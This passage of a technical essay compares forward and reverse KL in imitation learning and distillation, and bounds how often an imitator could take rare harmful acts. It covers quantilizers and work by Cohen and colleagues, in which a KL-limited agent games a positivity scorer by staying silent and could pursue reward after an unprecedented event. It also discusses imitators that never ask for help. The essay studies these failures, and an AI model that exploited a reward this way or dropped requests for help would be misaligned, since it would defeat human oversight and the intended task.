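At a minimum this must be zero, so the average logit is the same under teacher and student, and is one more moment that forward KL matches. Since ln q is z minus a term that depends only on the context, the average of −ln q is also the same under both. This average is the student's entropy under the student and the *cross-entropy* under the teacher. The cross-entropy equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, so the student's entropy does too. The wide bell curve from the driving example obeys the same identity.

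This identity can be tested on text without a teacher model, because cross-entropy requires only samples. The researchers tested it on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data are public. For models of different sizes, entropy and cross-entropy were nearly equal after pretraining on general text, and they were also nearly equal on the fine-tuning data after supervised fine-tuning. As expected, the identity failed on the pretraining data once fine-tuning had moved the models away from that data. Pythia, an older model family, gave the same result.

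*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* concludes that pretrained models put probability on text outside the range of the data instead of being overconfident about likely text. The identity does imply that a converged model is on average more random than the source of its text, but the extra randomness need not fall on text that nobody would write. For example, the student that says yes half the time gives only the teacher's two answers, but in the wrong proportions. The test also doesn't show how large the excess randomness is, because cross-entropy is the sum of the writers' own entropy and the model's forward KL, and nobody knows how to split that sum for human text.

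### The direction of KL and the source of the text

Language-model distillation usually pairs forward KL with text the teacher wrote and reverse KL with text the student wrote. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces on-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own text, to two 2024 papers, one by Agarwal and colleagues and one by Gu and colleagues. It reports that the developers of several recent models, including Qwen3 and GLM-5, have used this method or a similar one. If a student trained with reverse KL on its own text produces less varied text, either the divergence or the source of the training text could be the reason.

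To separate them, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* tried all four combinations. The student was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teachers were three larger Qwen3 models. Training used mathematics problems, and the researchers then measured the average entropy of each token as the student solved other problems. For every teacher, the four combinations came out in this order:

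| Who wrote the training text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student | highest entropy | third |
| Teacher | second | lowest entropy |

Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of the source of the training text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore seems to come from reverse KL, and sampling from the student partly offsets it. Each combination had only one training run, but the results were consistent across teachers, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

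The three teachers also differed less than their sizes suggest. Their developers had distilled all three from the same larger models, and the teachers had almost the same entropy on their own answers. Teacher size made little difference to the student, but the experiment didn't test teachers that behave more differently from one another.

Entropy per token is also a rough measure of dropped behavior. Suppose one student uses a single method to solve a problem but words it in many ways, while another alternates between two methods and words each the same way every time. The first has higher entropy, although the second has kept more of the teacher's methods. Identifying which methods a student has lost would require sorting whole solutions by method and comparing each method's frequency with the teacher's.

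### What experimenters minimize under the name of reverse KL

Fu and colleagues compared several versions of reverse-KL distillation on mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. In the standard version, the student writes an answer, and the training signal for each token is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. The alternative version compares the two models' probabilities over the tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probabilities at each point. Some runs of each version also masked (ignored) special tokens, such as end-of-text markers, because the teacher may give a piece of a marker a low probability only because it splits the marker differently from the student.

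| | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 |
| Standard version | 36.4 |
| Standard version, special tokens masked | 40.7 |
| Teacher's likeliest tokens | 41.7 |
| Teacher's likeliest tokens, special tokens masked | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Masking a few tokens raised the standard version's score by 4.3 points, more than half the gain from distillation itself. When both versions used masking, comparing sets of tokens scored only 0.8 points higher than comparing one token at a time. This small difference is in the same direction as Liu and colleagues' result that learners can learn faster from whole distributions than from grades for single actions.

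The teacher was a fine-tuned version of the student's starting model, so the policy class contained an exact match. The best student still recovered only about half of the difference in score. The rest of the gap must come from training, and anyone comparing divergences on such a student could easily mistake a training problem for a property of the objective.

Small changes to the set of tokens mattered even more when Fu and colleagues alternated training between mathematics and a household task. Using the teacher's most likely tokens gave an average mathematics score of 41.7. Using the student's most likely tokens plus the token it had generated gave 28.4, barely above the untrained student's score. With training on mathematics alone, the same two choices gave 41.7 and 41.9. All the variants count as reverse KL, and Fu and colleagues treat the comparisons as preliminary.

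Their preferred version also drops the penalty that leads people to choose reverse KL. It rescales both models' probabilities to add up to one within the teacher's set of likely tokens and ignores everything outside. If the student puts 5% of its probability outside the set but matches the teacher's proportions inside it, its loss at that position is zero. If the teacher gives the outside tokens a combined probability of one in a million, the full reverse KL would be 0.49 nats. Treating all the outside tokens as one extra category would keep most of this penalty. The toy model's simulations suggest that such choices also affect entropy, and that the direction depends on whether the student or the teacher selects the set.

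Another approximation ignores each token's effect on later ones. In the exact gradient of reverse KL over a whole answer, each token's update depends on its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. The standard version uses only the token's own log-ratio. Fu and colleagues show that this makes the gradient biased but much less noisy. For an answer of T tokens, their worst-case bound on the variance grows as T² instead of T⁴, which differ by a factor of a million at 1,000 tokens.

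In the two-step drive from earlier, the approximate gradient would train the imitator to steer back from the verge. But because this gradient ignores later steps, the imitator's bad driving on the verge would not strengthen the training signal to stay on the road.

Fu and colleagues observed a similar problem in text. When a student had started repeating itself, the teacher also gave high probability to another repetition, so the student received almost no penalty for continuing. The teacher might never have started the loop, but repetition is a reasonable prediction once the text is already repeating. The experiments did not test forward KL or measure diversity, so they don't show whether forward KL would have done better.

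### Whether direction still matters after enough training

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* also gives a reason to doubt that direction matters much in some cases. If a student can reproduce its teacher and starts close to it, training takes nearly the same path under both KLs. The logits show why. In a given context, one step of gradient training raises the logit of an act in proportion to

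forward KL: p(a) − q(a)

reverse KL: q(a) × [ln(p(a)/q(a)) + KL(q‖p)]

For a human who goes right half the time, these formulas give the following upward push on the imitator's logit for going right:

| Imitator goes right | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10% of the time | 0.400 | 0.198 |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.499 | 0.007 |

The first imitator learns equally fast under either objective. The last almost never takes the right-hand route. Forward KL pushes it back toward that route about 70 times as hard as reverse KL, because the reverse-KL push is proportional to how often the imitator already goes right. If training relies on the imitator's own attempts, it will also include a right turn only about once in 1,000 attempts.

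With enough training, reverse KL would restore the route in this example, since the human policy is available and has the lowest score, but a short experiment would still find the route missing. Low diversity after reverse-KL training can therefore mean either that the best available policy drops the behavior or that training stopped too early. An experimenter could tell these apart by training for longer or repeating the comparison with larger students. In the toy model, where the researchers could train to convergence, forward and reverse KL gave nearly the same entropy when there were few enough contexts for the student to fit, and clearly different entropies when there were more.

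The student's starting point also complicates the comparison. According to *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), studies of on-policy distillation typically start with a student that has already had some supervised training. That training uses forward KL, and reverse KL then modifies the result. If the first stage spread the student's probability widely, the second may only narrow it. If the first stage left a behavior with almost no probability, reverse KL will be slow to restore it.

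A student that starts close to its teacher can still lose diversity if the teacher changes during training. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the student itself with extra information, such as feedback on how to solve the problem. This information makes the teacher's answers less varied, so the student that copies them becomes less varied too, and so does the next version of the teacher. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* reports an experiment on this with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and chemistry questions. Under reverse KL, the model's entropy collapsed. An even mixture of forward and reverse KL kept entropy stable, but only if the teacher changed slowly. When the teacher was always the latest version of the student, entropy collapsed even with the mixture.

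In these runs, the settings changed performance by only a few percentage points as long as entropy did not collapse. So a student can become noticeably more or less random with little effect on its score, and a benchmark that only checks answers would probably not show which of several good approaches the student had stopped using.

The divergence named in a published result needs checking against the code. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* observes that other self-distillation papers did not find reverse KL to work best. It also notes that one apparent exception, by Shenfeld and colleagues, reports reverse KL in the text but uses forward KL in its code.

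A model meant to imitate people should be compared with people, because a teacher model can be a poor substitute. Fine-tuning reduced the OLMo 2 models' entropy even though it minimizes forward KL, because the fine-tuning data were less varied than ordinary text. Suppose that people's answers to some question have an entropy of 1 nat, the teacher's have 0.5 and a forward-KL student's have 0.7. The student is then more random than the teacher but less varied than people, and it may omit answers that people give but the teacher had already stopped giving.

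## How tightly each objective limits acts humans rarely take

A divergence measures how much the imitator's behavior as a whole differs from the human's. To judge the risk of one particular disaster, we need to know how often the imitator could cause it even when the divergence is small.

### The largest probability of one harmful act

Suppose a person takes some harmful act with probability r, one in a million, and the imitator takes it with probability x. Sort everything they might do into two outcomes, the harmful act and all other acts. Each KL then equals the KL between the two-outcome distributions plus a term for differences among the other acts. That term is never negative, so

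KL(p‖q) ≥ r ln(r/x) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − x)]

KL(q‖p) ≥ x ln(x/r) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − r)]

Both become equalities when the imitator takes all other acts in the human's proportions.

Suppose the divergence can be at most 0.01 nats. In the forward formula, the term r ln(r/x) is about −0.00001, small enough to ignore, which leaves −ln(1 − x) ≤ 0.01. The imitator can therefore take the act in up to 1 − e^−0.01, or 1.0%, of cases. In the reverse formula, x = 0.00157 gives 0.0116 − 0.0016 = 0.0100, so the imitator can take the act in up to about 0.16% of cases.

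If F contains the indicator of the harmful act, a moment-matching gap of at most 0.01 means that the imitator's probability x of the act is at most r + 0.01, where r is the human's probability. When r is very small, this limit is about 1.0%. If no function in F responds to the act, moment matching does not limit x. A likelihood-ratio bound of e^0.01 limits x to about 1.01r.

| Guarantee | Human rate one in a million, budget 0.01 | Human rate one in a million, budget 0.7 | Human rate one in a trillion, budget 0.01 |
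|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.0% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Reverse KL | 0.16% | 6.9% | 0.05% |
| Moment gap, act included in F | 1.0% | 70% | 1.0% |
| Likelihood ratio at most e^budget | 1.01 in a million | 2.0 in a million | 1.01 in a trillion |

The reverse-KL limit is six or seven times tighter than the forward-KL limit in the first two columns. But even with the small budget, it lets the imitator take the act about 1,600 times as often as the human does. The human rate appears in the reverse-KL formula only inside a logarithm, so making the act a million times rarer for the human lowers the limit by only a factor of three. The same change hardly affects the forward-KL and moment limits.

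The moment limit stays near 1% even for an act the human never takes, whereas a finite reverse KL rules such an act out. This matters for an agent that maximizes reward while staying within a total variation budget of a trusted policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that such an agent makes only the acts with the highest expected reward more likely than they are under the trusted policy. If the reward has a flaw, the agent uses the whole budget to exploit it.

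### Keeping the act near the human rate

A bound on KL divergence can keep the imitator from taking a rare act more than ten times as often as the human, but only if the bound is tiny. For an act the human takes one time in a million, it is 0.000014 nats under reverse KL and 0.000007 under forward KL. With a million candidate policies and 99% confidence, the sampling term ln(N/δ)/n falls to 0.000014 only after about 1.3 million recordings, ignoring constant factors. The best available policy must also be that close to the human, and more recordings can't make it closer.

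A likelihood-ratio bound works differently because it limits the largest value of ln(q/p), while reverse KL limits only its average over what the imitator does. If nothing is more than e^b times as likely under the imitator, its reverse KL is at most b, but the converse fails. The bound also carries over to costs. If every act has some cost, zero or more, then

E_q[cost] = Σ q(a) cost(a) ≤ e^b Σ p(a) cost(a) = e^b E_p[cost]

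so the imitator's average cost is at most e^b times the human's, even if nobody knows which acts are costly. Neither KL gives a bound in proportion to the human's cost.

On long tasks, all these limits depend on the total over the trajectory. A reverse KL of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 1 nat over 100 steps, which allows a disaster that happens on one in a million human drives to happen on 9.5% of the imitator's. A forward KL of 1 nat allows 63%. Likelihood ratios multiply across steps, so a ratio of e^G per step allows e^(HG) over H steps, as Liu and colleagues note. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.01 per step allows a total ratio of 2.7, but a ratio of 10 per step allows 10¹⁰⁰, which is too large to guarantee anything.

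### When dropping behavior limits the ratio

Mode-seeking can supply a likelihood-ratio bound if the imitator drops behavior and changes nothing else. Let S be the set of acts it keeps, and let p(S) be the share of human behavior in that set. An imitator that equals the human policy conditioned on S has

q(a) = p(a)/p(S) for acts in S, and q(a) = 0 for all others

If an imitator takes only acts in a set S, with the same relative probabilities as the human, no act becomes more than 1/p(S) times as likely, where p(S) is the probability that the human's act is in S. The reverse KL is exactly −ln p(S), so the largest ratio is e raised to the reverse KL. If S covers half of human behavior, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats, and an act the human takes once in a million times happens at most twice in a million. An arbitrary imitator with about the same reverse KL could take that act up to 6.9% of the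 time.

The narrow bell curve to the right of the tree has this property. The driver's policy is half a left-hand hump and half a right-hand hump, so at every position her probability density is at least half that of the right-hand hump alone. An imitator that reproduces only the right-hand hump therefore never does anything more than twice as often as the driver, and it hits the tree exactly as rarely as she does.

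A policy class that lacks the full human policy may also lack the conditioned one. If every bell curve in the class has a standard deviation of 0.7 meters instead of the driver's 0.5, the best imitator under reverse KL is the one-route curve described earlier. Of its 0.84 nats, 0.69 comes from dropping a route and 0.14 from being too wide. A conditioned policy with a reverse KL of 0.84 would do any act at most 2.3 times as often as the driver. The one-route curve hits the tree nearly 70 times as often as she does. Its density at the middle of the tree is about 4,800 times hers, and this ratio grows without limit far out to the right.

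A developer can't tell from a trained imitator's reverse KL how much of it comes from dropped behavior and how much from added behavior. Dropping behavior at worst scales up the probabilities of the remaining behavior, while added behavior can be far more dangerous per nat. A developer who wants the likelihood-ratio bound has to establish it separately.

Conditioning on whole trajectories can also produce large ratios. The driver who slips with 10% probability at each of 100 steps completes only one drive in 38,000 without slipping. An imitator that drives as she does but never slips is her policy conditioned on those drives. Its reverse KL is 10.5 nats, and it makes each of those drives 38,000 times as likely. Never slipping is probably an improvement, but any dangerous drive that happens to contain no slips also becomes 38,000 times as likely.

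### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used conditioning deliberately in her 2016 proposal for *quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, for example actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by a utility function, then picks at random from the top share of the distribution, which is the top 10% for a 0.1-quantilizer.

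A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of human actions, ranked by utility, is the human policy conditioned on a set S with p(S) = 0.1, except in how it treats actions exactly at the cutoff. Carey (2019) proves in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that this quantilizer takes no action more than 10 times as often as the human does. If the human takes an act once in a million choices, the quantilizer therefore takes it at most once in 100,000. The quantilizer's reverse KL from the human policy is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Another policy with the same reverse KL could take that act 20% of the time.

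The main difference is that reverse KL favors behavior that is common and easy for the policy class to fit, whereas a quantilizer favors behavior that scores well on a utility function its designer supplies. The designer can get this function wrong in unknown ways, and the likelihood-ratio bound is meant to limit the resulting harm. If a harm the function leaves out averages 0.01 when the human acts, it averages at most 0.1 under a 0.1-quantilizer.

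Taylor also proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee in this setting. Carey restates the result and explains that it holds when the utility function may overrate an action by any amount but can't underrate one by more than a known amount. If overrating is limited and underrating is not, either plain imitation or full optimization gives the better guarantee.

Carey adds that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, any strategy that always picks one exact action loses the protection. The human has zero probability of choosing exactly that angle, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and an adversarially chosen penalty could fall entirely on it. In practice nobody would penalize one exact angle but not the angles next to it, but a formal likelihood-ratio bound still requires the imitator to randomize as people do.

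A writer for Forethought, replying to a reader's comment, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Carey tried the simplest method, behavior cloning on only the highest-scoring demonstrations, in three simulated tasks whose stated reward differed from the real goal. In Hopper, for example, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, while the real goal was to stay up and cover ground. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the stated reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than it on the real goal. The strictest quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee.

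Carey points out that these quantilizers learned only from samples of the base distribution and only approximated an ideal quantilizer. Behavior cloning minimizes forward KL, so it can add behavior that none of the selected demonstrations contain, and the factor of 1/0.1 then no longer holds. In the Hopper policy, for example, the network predicted the probabilities of three movements for each joint, −1, 0 and 1, and the robot made the average movement. If the demonstrators pushed a joint forward half the time and back half the time, the robot would hold it still, which none of them did, just as the average steering angle leads into the tree.

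Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's summary, and depend heavily on the base distribution. Choosing each of 100 actions from its own top 10% could make a sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the bound is useful only if the quantilizer ranks whole plans or trajectories.

### The case for mode-seeking

People who prefer reverse KL for safety often argue that a mode-seeking imitator only does what people do. Ke and colleagues make a careful version of this argument for tasks in which the human's dominant behavior is desirable, and they add that an imitator that always turns the same way fails predictably. In its general form, the argument needs four claims:

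1. Reverse KL heavily penalizes acts the human would hardly ever take.
2. An imitator with the lowest available reverse KL therefore does a selection of what the human does and nothing else.
3. What the human does is acceptable, so any selection from it is acceptable.
4. Training minimizes the reverse KL from the actual human.

Reverse KL does penalize acts humans rarely take more heavily than forward KL does. Ke and colleagues describe the penalty as arbitrarily large, and for a fixed imitator it does grow without limit as the human rate approaches zero. But the imitator can offset this growth by taking the act somewhat less often. In the table, a threefold reduction is enough to offset a million-fold drop in the human rate.

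The best imitator only selects from human behavior if its policy class contains a conditioned human policy that scores better than every alternative. If the peaks the class can represent are too wide, the best imitator picks one route but also puts probability on acts outside it. This is less of a problem for expressive models, which can fit one route closely, but such a model might also fit both routes and have no need to drop either.

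A selection from acceptable behavior can also be unacceptable. Suppose a driver speeds on 1% of her drives, and nearly all her crashes happen then. An imitator that reproduced only those drives would crash almost 100 times as often as she does without doing anything new. Minimizing reverse KL makes this outcome unlikely, because keeping only those drives gives a reverse KL of 4.6 nats, but it can still happen if the model class fits her ordinary driving badly enough. A selection can also leave out the occasional precautions that keep people's ordinary behavior safe.

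The claim about training is the weakest, because nobody can compute the human's probabilities. One workaround is to train a classifier to estimate the ratio q/p, but the estimate is least reliable where the guarantee matters most. Arenz and Neumann note that the ratio is especially hard to estimate in regions that the expert or the current imitator never visits. The other is to replace the human with a learned model, but the imitator can then copy anything the model added to the human's behavior.

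### Close to a model of the human, far from the human

Cohen and colleagues prove that a small KL from a stand-in puts no limit on the KL from the human, even if the stand-in is a good model of the human. Suppose the human never takes some act, while the stand-in and the imitator both take it 0.5% of the time and otherwise behave as the human does. The forward KL from the human to the stand-in is 0.005 nats and the reverse KL from the imitator to the stand-in is zero, but the reverse KL from the imitator to the human is infinite.

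The errors also add up when the person's rate is above zero. If a person takes an act once in a million times, a stand-in with a forward KL of 0.01 nats may take it 1.0% of the time. An imitator with a reverse KL of 0.01 nats from the stand-in may then take it 2.7% of the time. In that case, its reverse KL from the person would be about 0.25 nats, 25 times the value measured against the stand-in. A likelihood-ratio bound measured against the stand-in has the same weakness, since a maximum ratio of 2 would let the imitator take the act about 2% of the time.

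A stand-in is most likely to contain such errors in situations unlike its training data. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized stand-in that considers every computable model of the human and gives models with shorter programs more initial weight. Each of these models has a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event E occurs and then pursues a given reward. Recordings made before E can't lower the variant's weight relative to the original's, because both models make the same predictions until then. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

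A policy that starts pursuing the reward after E therefore has a KL of at most Δ ln 2 nats from the stand-in, however long it goes on. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the total is at most 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per step over a million steps. The proof holds however safe the human was. More recordings help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that no data set contains.

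In this setting the agent maximizes a reward within a KL budget, so it can search for the stand-in's errors and exploit them. An imitator that only minimizes reverse KL has no such incentive, so the result is less alarming for imitation. But mode-seeking can lead to a similar failure, because reverse KL favors modes that are easy to fit. Suppose a stand-in gives 0.1% of its probability to some simple, repetitive kind of text that people never write, and a limited student can reproduce that text perfectly. If the student produces only that text, its reverse KL is −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats. If its best attempt at ordinary text is off by 0.01 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a reverse KL of 10 nats. Training that starts from ordinary text might never find the repetitive solution, even though its reverse KL is lower.

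Cohen and colleagues tested part of their theory on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies were, and higher scores gave the agent more reward. The design of the agent's network kept its KL from Mixtral within a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

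With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, because after those Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly the whole budget in the same way but succeeded only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing transcripts, judged Mixtral's own teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to track the total divergence.

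Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent was further from people than from Mixtral. An imitator that reproduces only one in 22,000 of the human's conversations has a reverse KL of 10 nats, by the conditioning formula. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they guess that the agent's divergence from people exceeded 10 nats. That is plausible, but they did not count such conversations, and an agent that is silent only part of the time needs less divergence than the formula implies. They also acknowledge that Mixtral is not the idealized predictor of their theorem and that the experiment didn't test whether the best strategies are generally simple.

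### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the stand-in with the conservative learner from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This learner keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model predicts that the driver will cut across the verge once in a million times, another predicts 1% of the time, and both predict that she will otherwise go straight on. If the two models are equally credible, an ordinary Bayesian average gives cutting across a probability of 0.5%. The conservative learner gives it one in a million and gives going straight on 99%. The remaining 1% of the time, it asks the driver what to do.

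If the true human policy is in the set, the learner never takes an action more often than the human would in the same situation, so the likelihood ratio of learner to human is at most 1. A reverse KL measured against this learner is also at least as large as the one measured against the human, so a small measured value guarantees that the reverse KL against the human is small too. For a suitable choice of set, the human policy stays in it forever with high probability, and the learner asks for help less often over time.

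The method needs a person on hand, and it cannot be computed exactly for realistic models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

The guarantee also assumes that the model class contains the human policy. If it doesn't, choosing the lowest probability among the candidate models may not help. Suppose the candidate models of the two-route driver are all single bell curves. The curve centered on the right-hand route gives the tree almost no probability, so the learner hardly ever hits the tree while that curve remains in the set. But the first time the driver passes on the left, the odds favoring the wide curve centered on the tree over the right-hand curve grow by a factor of about e⁷⁰, and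 the right-hand curve drops out. The models that remain after many recordings are those with the lowest forward KL, which are all close to the wide curve, so even the lowest probability they give to hitting the tree is about a quarter.

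## What is lost when minority human behavior is dropped

The conservative learner is safe partly because it asks a person what to do when its models disagree. People ask for help too, and they also stop work, refuse requests and report problems, though usually not often. An imitator that keeps only common behavior may lose these habits, which is the main safety reason to prefer one that covers everything the human does.

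### The argument for coverage

One argument for keeping rare human behavior is that some of it prevents harm. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that needing less human help can make a robot cheaper to run, but withholding help it needs can make it less safe. Older language models asked for clarification less often than people. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), GPT-3.5 wrote one side of recorded conversations, and in one collection it asked for clarification 84.8% less often than the people had. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that assistants clarified significantly less often than their users had to repair a misunderstanding.

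When an imitator drops acts that make up a share m of human behavior, its reverse KL can be as low as −ln(1 − m), whatever the acts are for. Suppose a driver stops in one situation in a thousand because something looks wrong. An imitator that never stops there but otherwise matches her has a reverse KL of about 0.001 nats. If her steering normally varies with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, an imitator that always steers a fifth of a degree off course has about the same reverse KL.

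An imitator that always carries on where the human sometimes stops doesn't always cause much more harm than she does. Suppose she stops at a certain junction 1% of the time, at random, and the imitator never stops there. She drives on the other 99% of the time, so her stops prevent only 1% of the harm that always driving on would cause, and that harm happens at most 1/0.99 times as often with the imitator as with her.

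But suppose she stops because there is a cyclist on the verge, and the imitator's camera doesn't cover the verge. The imitator then drives at a cyclist in 1% of its passes, which she never does. Its reverse KL, calculated from what the camera shows, is still only 0.010 nats. The likelihood-ratio bound doesn't apply, because it holds only if the human and the imitator respond to the same information.

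### A small loss at each step and a large one over the task

Dropping an unusual choice can also be dangerous when the choice comes up many times. Suppose a person works through a 100-step task and asks for help with 10% probability at each step. The imitator never asks, but otherwise chooses as she does. Its reverse KL at each step is only −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, and it takes each of the remaining actions only 1.11 times as often as she does.

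The probability that the person finishes all 100 steps without asking anyone is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. The imitator always finishes without asking. By dropping a behavior at each step, it therefore adds one over the whole trajectory that the person almost never shows. The imitator's reverse KL over the trajectory is 100 × 0.105, or 10.5 nats.

The difference matters if mistakes are found by asking for help. Suppose the person makes a mistake at step 50 and a helper would notice it at the next request. The probability that the mistake remains at the end of the task is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the imitator makes the same mistake, it always remains, because the imitator never asks for help.

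Dropping the requests gives a reverse KL of 10.5 nats over a trajectory, which is large, so minimizing reverse KL over trajectories will not drop them if the policy class contains something better. An imitator that asks at random 10% of the time would have a reverse KL of zero. But suppose the steps all look alike and the imitator must always take the same action in the same situation, so it can only always ask or never ask. Never asking has a reverse KL of at least 0.105 nats per step and always asking has 2.30, so minimizing reverse KL selects never asking. Forward KL is infinite for both, so it can't be used to choose between them.

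Moment matching detects the loss if F contains the number of requests per task, which averages 10 for the person and 0 for the imitator. However, an imitator can close this gap by asking at each of the first ten steps and never again, so a mistake at step 50 would still go uncorrected every time.

### Three kinds of minority behavior

Those requests for help are rare choices in a common situation. Behavior can also be rare because the situation is rare, or because only a few people have the habit.

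Braking in an emergency is the normal choice in a rare situation. Suppose emergencies make up 0.1% of the situations a driver meets and she always brakes in them, but the imitator brakes in only 1% of them. If it matches her everywhere else, its average forward KL per situation is

0.001 × −ln 0.01 = 0.0046 nats

or about 0.005. An imitator that always brakes in emergencies but steers half a degree off course the rest of the time scores 0.0050 nats, so forward KL slightly favors the one that hardly ever brakes. Forward KL does become infinite if the imitator never brakes, but a 1% chance of braking is enough to keep the penalty small.

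Reverse KL doesn't reliably preserve emergency braking either. It is infinite if the driver never fails to brake and the imitator sometimes does. But if she brakes in 99.9% of emergencies and both meet emergencies equally often, it averages only 0.007 nats, even though the imitator fails to brake 990 times as often as she does.

With moment matching, the outcome depends on which functions F contains. If F contains only the overall frequency of braking, the gap between human and imitator is about 0.1 percentage points, and the imitator can close it by braking at random on empty roads. Adding "fails to brake in an emergency" to F rules this out, but the gap is still about 0.1 points when averaged over all situations. The designer has to average over emergencies alone, where the gap is 99 points.

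If a minority of drivers have a consistent habit and an imitator drops it, reverse KL penalizes the omission once per drive, however many of their actions are missing. Suppose 5% of drivers stop at every unguarded railway crossing and the others never stop. An imitator that never stops has a reverse KL of −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats, whether the drive includes one crossing or a hundred. This is because drivers who pass the first crossing without stopping will pass all the others too, so the imitator's later behavior exactly matches that of those drivers. If every driver instead stopped at random at 5% of crossings, the average number of missing stops would be the same, but the imitator's reverse KL over a hundred crossings would be 5.1 nats.

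An imitator that stops at random at 5% of crossings matches the average frequency of stops in the divided population. But nobody in that population drives this way, and the imitator doesn't reproduce the consistently careful drivers. To detect this, F must include a function that depends on several acts by the same driver, such as "stops at two crossings in a row", which averages 5% for the real drivers and 0.25% for the imitator.

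### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers have tested whether imitators preserve minority behavior by having language models answer surveys in place of people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe the ideal for such a simulation in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call a model *distributionally pluralistic* if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, and they suggest that the idea could also apply to drivers on a road.

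One study compared several language models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In nearly every comparison, the training moved the model's answers away from people's. For Gemma 7B, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and US survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers measure such mismatches but few try to train a model to match a distribution of human values.

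*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models' answers with human answers from 20 data sets, including opinion surveys and moral dilemmas. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human distribution, and 0 means no better than giving every answer equal probability. The best model scored 40.8. In 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning (the assistant training) raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and on the most divided questions tuning made the match worse. The correlation between disagreement and improvement was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, which hide the variation within each group.

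Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the direction of KL, since pretraining minimizes forward KL and reinforcement learning from human feedback minimizes a reverse KL. Their data fit this explanation but can't establish it. They also asked the tuned models to state a percentage for each answer, but read the probabilities directly from the base models (those without assistant training). A model's stated percentages may reflect how divided people are even if its own answers don't vary that way.

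In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose the first or last of five options with equal probability. It chose the same one in practically all of 200 attempts. This resembles the example of the driver with two routes, except that here the instructions give the correct proportions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe such distributions, its descriptions were nearly exact.

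GPT-4o then answered opinion questions as people with a given race, sex, age, education, income and party. For 57% of the combinations of persona and question, it gave the same answer all 50 times. Real people who share those six characteristics disagree, so a persona that stands for all of them should give varied answers, even if one person might repeat the same answer. The combined answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey, on a scale from 0 to 1 (half the sum used earlier). Asking the model to state the population's distribution directly reduced this to 0.22.

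Jang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that reverse KL is the whole explanation. They measured how far OLMo 2 was from five distributions it had been told to reproduce, after each stage of its training:

| Training completed | Distance from the stated distribution |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

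Supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes forward KL, accounts for about 40% of the total increase. Forward KL covers only what is in the training data, so if the data show one good answer per question, the model can learn to give only one answer.

### What happens to minority groups

A simulation can also misrepresent groups of people. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had three pairs of base and assistant models answer 59 questions about economics as though in an interview, with another model sorting the answers into the survey's categories. They ran the test for the general population and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. The average total variation distances from people's answers were:

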